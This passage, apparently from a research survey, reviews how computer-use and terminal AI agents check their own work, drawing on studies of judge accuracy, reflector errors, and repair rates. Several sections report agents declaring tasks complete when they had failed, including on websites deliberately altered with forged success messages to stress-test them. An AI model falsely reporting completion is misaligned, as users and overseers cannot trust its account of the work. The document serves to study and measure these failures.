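| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 3% | +11.4 points | +2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 9% | +12.3 | +2.4 |
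| Universal Verifier | 99% | 32% | +12.6 | +0.6 |
| VeriCUA, abstentions reject | 86% | 29% | +10.9 | +0.4 |
| VeriCUA, abstentions pass | 68% | 3% | +9.5 | +2.2 |

These are illustrations, because the judges were tested on different attempts and the two rates come from a single agent. Still, the judges' ranking changes with the agent's strength. The strictest judge does best for the weaker agent but loses most of its benefit with the stronger one.

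Real agents' results differ from such estimates. In *OSReward*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash perform almost identically as judges. But in VLAA-GUI, where each model judged its own work, the completion check helped Sonnet on OSWorld and lowered Gemini's score, with the same 50-step limit for both.

The gap is even larger for Claude Opus 4.8. It approved only 11% of failed attempts in *OSReward*, the best overall result, but as StateAct's finish gate it passed nearly nine in ten of the imperfect results it checked, even though it could read the files. The attempts in *OSReward* came from several families of models, and many of their failures were obvious to a careful reader. StateAct's gate checked long workflows, where one wrong value among dozens is enough to fail. It also used the same model as the agent and often made the same mistakes.

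An accuracy test also uses one verdict per attempt, whereas a rejected agent usually claims completion again. If a judge approves 20% of failed results and its errors are independent, an agent that presents three failed results has a 49% chance of getting at least one approved. The errors are not independent, since judges in *OSReward* changed only 6% to 9% of their verdicts when they judged the same attempt again. The true chance is therefore between 20% and 49%, depending on how much the agent changes the result between claims.

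## Where self-checking fails in recorded runs

Records of failed runs help explain where a judge's wrong verdicts come from and what the agent does after them. A self-check saves a failing run only if the agent carries it out, reads the screen correctly, has access to the facts it needs, draws the right conclusion and then repairs the error. A failure at any of these five stages can lead to a false completion, which ended most of VLAA-GUI's failed runs.

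### The agent does not check

Some agents never test whether their last action had any effect, because their harness doesn't require it. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in the tools that take screenshots, deliver clicks and report results for 40 open-source agents that operate websites, desktops and phones. In 26 of the 40, the harness let the agent keep acting without any sign of progress.

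One of these agents, computer_use_ootb, had to pick an option from a dropdown list. It opened the list and took a screenshot, but the screenshot closed the list. The agent saw a closed list and opened it again, repeating this cycle indefinitely. The program did not check whether the list was open or count repeated actions.

In other cases the harness reports success without confirming it. One function in the browser agent Skyvern performs an action and returns "completed" without checking the page again. Another agent, gemini-browser, reported saving a file when it had written none.

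Developers can fix such faults in ordinary code. Shao and colleagues wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for missing checks. In 20 further agents, it found 86 of 112 real defects, and 64 of its 150 reports were false alarms. It missed a larger share of the absent progress checks than of most other defects, because the relevant code often spans several files. Such fixes may help a strong agent only slightly, however. VLAA-GUI's loop detector, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only a small benefit.

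### The agent misreads the screen

An agent that compares the screens before and after an action can still misjudge the result. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined an agent built like Mobile-Agent-v3, with a reflector after every action and GUI-Owl-32B as its backbone. The agent failed 223 tasks on OSWorld-Verified, and the researchers traced 61 of these failures (27%) to wrong verdicts by the reflector. In 43 of the 61, the reflector misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the change correctly but misjudged whether the action had succeeded.

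Self-checking can fail when a correct action barely changes the screen. In one run, the agent had to turn the "2" in "H2O" into a subscript. It clicked correctly beside the character, but the only visible effect was a thin text cursor. The reflector found no change and reported a failure. The agent repeated the correct click three more times with the same result, and the task failed.

The reflector can also miss damage elsewhere on a busy screen. In a spreadsheet task, the agent typed a course into the Wednesday 12:00 slot of a timetable, but the same action deleted the contents of other cells. The reflector found the right text in the target cell and approved the step. Spreadsheets were the worst affected overall, with 23 of 37 failures in LibreOffice Calc traced to the reflector, compared with none of the 11 failures in the image editor GIMP.

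To reduce these errors, Ma and colleagues use image processing to find the changes before the model judges them:

1. A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel, turns the changed areas into rectangles and merges neighbouring ones. It draws the same numbered red boxes on both screenshots and marks the position of the click on the earlier one.
2. The model receives the marked screenshots and the bare action, such as a click at (519, 232), but not the purpose of the click. It describes the change in each box and labels it as relevant or as noise, such as an update of the clock.
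3. The program redraws the screenshots without the noise boxes. In a second call, the model receives these images, the descriptions and the purpose of the action, and gives a verdict.

Withholding the purpose in the second step should make the model describe what happened rather than what it expected. The ablation used GUI-Owl-32B on OSWorld-Verified.

| Reflector | Success |
|---|---|
| One call, plain screenshots | 37.9% |
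| One call, with boxes | 38.1% |
| Two calls, no boxes | 42.1% |
| Two calls, with boxes | 44.8% |
| Two calls, with boxes, purpose included in the first call | 43.5% |
| Two calls, with boxes, no screenshots in the second call | 34.3% |

Boxes alone gained one task, separating the description from the verdict gained 15, and the two together gained 25. Most of the improvement from Andrade and colleagues' two-step judge also came from splitting one prompt into two calls. Including the purpose in the first call lost five tasks, which could be noise. Basing the verdict only on the written descriptions did worse than the original reflector, probably because the descriptions leave out the page layout.

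Averaged over three runs, the full method raised success by 4.3 to 7.4 points on OSWorld-Verified with four different backbones, and by 3.2 to 6.0 points on WindowsAgentArena. Standard deviations were at most 1.1 points, so noise can't explain the gains. Tasks took 13% to 16% longer. The new reflector saved about four tasks for each one it caused to fail on OSWorld-Verified, and a little over two on WindowsAgentArena.

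### The evidence is missing or false

In one failure that Shao and colleagues reproduced, UI-TARS-desktop had to send a greeting on WhatsApp. While it works, this agent shrinks its interface to a small transparent window that stays on top of the desktop. It typed the message and tried to click the send button, but its own window covered that spot and received the click, so the message was never sent. The screenshot showed the button but not which window would receive the click.

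Timing can also mislead a self-check. In the cua agent, the tool reported that a key press had succeeded before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. Of the 335 failures, 119 led to wrong behaviour without an error that stopped the run.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026), Yin, Guan and colleagues deliberately created misleading situations. They built 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites, including a shop, a mail service and a stock-trading site. Each agent tried every task on the normal site and on a version altered with changes such as decoy products, delays, temporary errors or false success messages. The instruction and goal stay the same, and a competent user can work around the change. A script scores each attempt by checking the data stored on the site.

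In one task, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, but the altered site showed a forged success message and recorded nothing. The agent declared the task finished at step 5 without opening the order to check its status. The same agent completed the return on the normal site.

The agent could have found the true status one page away, but it didn't look. Forged success messages of this kind appeared in 504 of the 3,114 altered runs by the six agents that read pages as text, and 70% of those runs failed. The agents' prompt included an instruction to verify that the task was complete before reporting it.

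The table covers the same six agents. The last column gives the share of failures among the altered runs that each agent declared finished.

| Agent | Success, normal site | Success, altered site | Declared finished but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |
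| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |

The Gemini and GPT agents ended 99% to 100% of their altered runs by declaring completion, so their declarations were almost useless for telling whether a run had succeeded. The two Claude models declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but their declarations were no more accurate.

These rates come from sites altered to mislead. If the Gemini and GPT agents also declared nearly every run on the normal sites finished, between 28% and 67% of those declarations were false, compared with 54% to 85% on the altered sites. People also did worse on the altered sites. On 140 of the tasks, their first attempts succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76% on the normal sites.

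Three further agents, which received only screenshots, completed 10% to 34% of the tasks on the normal sites. Many of their altered runs ended without any declaration. More than half of their classified failures were failures to act, mostly the same action repeated without progress, so such agents would benefit more from better clicking than from better checking.

### The agent misjudges what it sees

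Sometimes the agent describes the evidence correctly and still reaches the wrong verdict. In a run from the desktop study, the user wanted an image exported as "export.jpg". The agent didn't clear the old file name properly before typing, and the field ended up containing "export.jpg.jpg". The improved reflector noticed the doubled ending, attributed it to the system and judged it harmless. The agent then exported the file under the wrong name.

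The agent with the original reflector had completed this task, but only because its actor replaced the whole name. Marking the changed regions can't prevent this kind of misjudgement, since the reflector had already identified the change. The new method cut failures caused by misidentified changes from 43 to 14, but failures caused by misjudged success only from 18 to 13.

Its prompt also encourages lenient verdicts by telling the model to accept partial progress and to treat a value very close to the target as a success. This is reasonable for a single step in a longer edit but risky if no later check applies the exact requirement.

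A similar error occurred on the trading site built by Yin and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all shares of the worst-performing stock and spend the proceeds on the best-performing one. The site first rejected the orders with errors, and the agent sensibly switched to another order form. The site then returned a false acceptance, with the status "pending" visible on the page. The agent reported that it had sold the shares and placed the purchase order, but no trade had gone through.

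In both runs the agent interpreted a warning sign as harmless, much as judges with agreement bias do. A rule requiring the saved file name or completed trade to match the request exactly would have rejected both runs.

### The agent sees the error and cannot repair it

In another run from the desktop study, the agent had to move a table to the bottom of a slide. Its first drag changed nothing, and its second moved the text instead of the table. The reflector reported both failures, but the agent didn't undo the second drag. It kept dragging, the reflector approved the later steps, and the agent saved a slide with the wrong layout. Repairing the slide required the same precise selecting and dragging that had already failed.

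The best measurements of this stage come from agents that type commands and read text output, with no graphical interface. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

For each run, three language models marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution and labelled the result of the agent's first round of self-checks. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test. The test showed whether the first solution was right, regardless of what the agent had concluded.

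The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs. Their checks exposed an error in 61% of the wrong solutions, and when a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. However, a solution that passed the agent's checks was right only 52% of the time. The agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so they corrected about 30% of their wrong first solutions.

| Model | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Success, first solution → end of run |
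|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 75% | 49% → 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 71% | 49% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 68% | 41% → 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 33% | 21% → 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70% | 24% | 12% → 27% |
| Average of all ten | 61% | 49% | 32% → 57% |

The weakest models detected the largest share of their errors but repaired the fewest. Their mistakes are probably cruder, such as programs that crash, while strong models' remaining mistakes are harder to detect. Strong models improve most after their first solution because they can fix the errors they find.

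The detection rates cover only the first round of checks. For GPT-5.5, repairs of errors found in that round account for about 19 of the 29 points gained. Most of the rest probably came from problems the agent found or fixed later. The rates also contain some labelling error, since the three models agreed with corrected human labels on 77% to 87% of a small sample.

GUI agents may well do worse than this because their mistakes can be harder to locate and undo. The only sign of an error may be a missing cursor, without the line number a compiler would give. To recover, a GUI agent has to find and click its way back, whereas a terminal agent can rewrite the whole file.

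Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, measured a simpler form of repair on phones, returning to a valid route after a wrong turn. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps. They mapped each app's screens and the actions that lead between them. A model then compared video of each run with the map and labelled every step as on the route, off it, without effect, or a return to it.

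Eleven models made 3,718 runs of at most 15 actions each. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% contained a detour or a loop. A detour can leave unwanted changes in the app even if the task succeeds.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, but with detailed instructions it returned to the route after only 56% of its detours, the lowest share of any model. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 17% of the tasks and returned after 82% of its detours. These figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at repairing the same error. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B left the route far more often, so many of its detours may have been easy to reverse, while GPT-5.6 Sol probably made fewer easy mistakes and was left with ones that were harder to undo.

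### How far these records establish causes

A wrong verdict in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure, because successful runs also contain wrong verdicts. The original reflector in the desktop study was right on 80% of steps. If its errors were independent, only about one in nine ten-step runs would have no wrong verdict. The agent still completed 38% of its tasks, so many runs must have succeeded despite a wrong verdict.

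Replacing the reflector is a better test. Failures traced to it fell by 34, from 61 to 27, but total failures fell by only 24 because failures from other causes rose from 162 to 172. Some tasks that no longer failed because of the reflector probably failed for another reason. Counting the failures blamed on a component therefore overstates how many more tasks would succeed with a better version.

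Each agent faced the same task on the original and altered websites, so the alteration explains most of the drop in success. The drop persisted when Yin and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment. In a separate test with three agents, success fell steadily as the number of forged responses rose from zero to three.

In 75% of the classified failures of the six text-reading agents, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing. The experiment doesn't show which stage of checking failed, because this label depends on how the run ended. It covers agents that misread the page, gave up on a repair or never checked at all.

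For the tool failures, by contrast, the evidence is stronger on causes than on frequency. Shao and colleagues identified the faulty code and confirmed each failure through developers' fixes or by reproducing it, which is good evidence of the cause in a particular case. But they confirmed 99 defects from users' reports and then reached 335 by searching the other agents for the same mistakes, so the totals don't estimate how often a user would meet each failure.

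GraceBench and the terminal study rely partly on correlations. Among phone runs that left the route under similar conditions, 26% succeeded if the agent returned within three steps and 13% if it didn't. Zhang and colleagues point out that some errors are harder than others, which could produce this gap even if returning early had no effect. Even among runs that recovered from every such detour, only 31% succeeded.

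Across the ten terminal models, the repair rate and final success have a correlation of 0.98, partly because every repaired solution also counts as a final success.

Luo and colleagues trained three smaller models on demonstrations of checking and repair. The student model wrote the first solution, a stronger model took over from there, and training used only the stronger model's part. Success on TerminalBench rose by 10 to 17 points, compared with 1 to 9 points when the stronger model demonstrated the whole task. Better checking accounts for only part of the gain, because the students' first solutions also improved, by 5.5 points on average, compared with 7.2 points gained after the first solution.

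A direct test would correct one verdict in a recorded run, resume from that point many times, and compare the results with those of resumed runs that keep the original verdict. Canale and Soulis did something close to this with actions in simulated shop work. None of these five studies ran such a test on a graphical interface.
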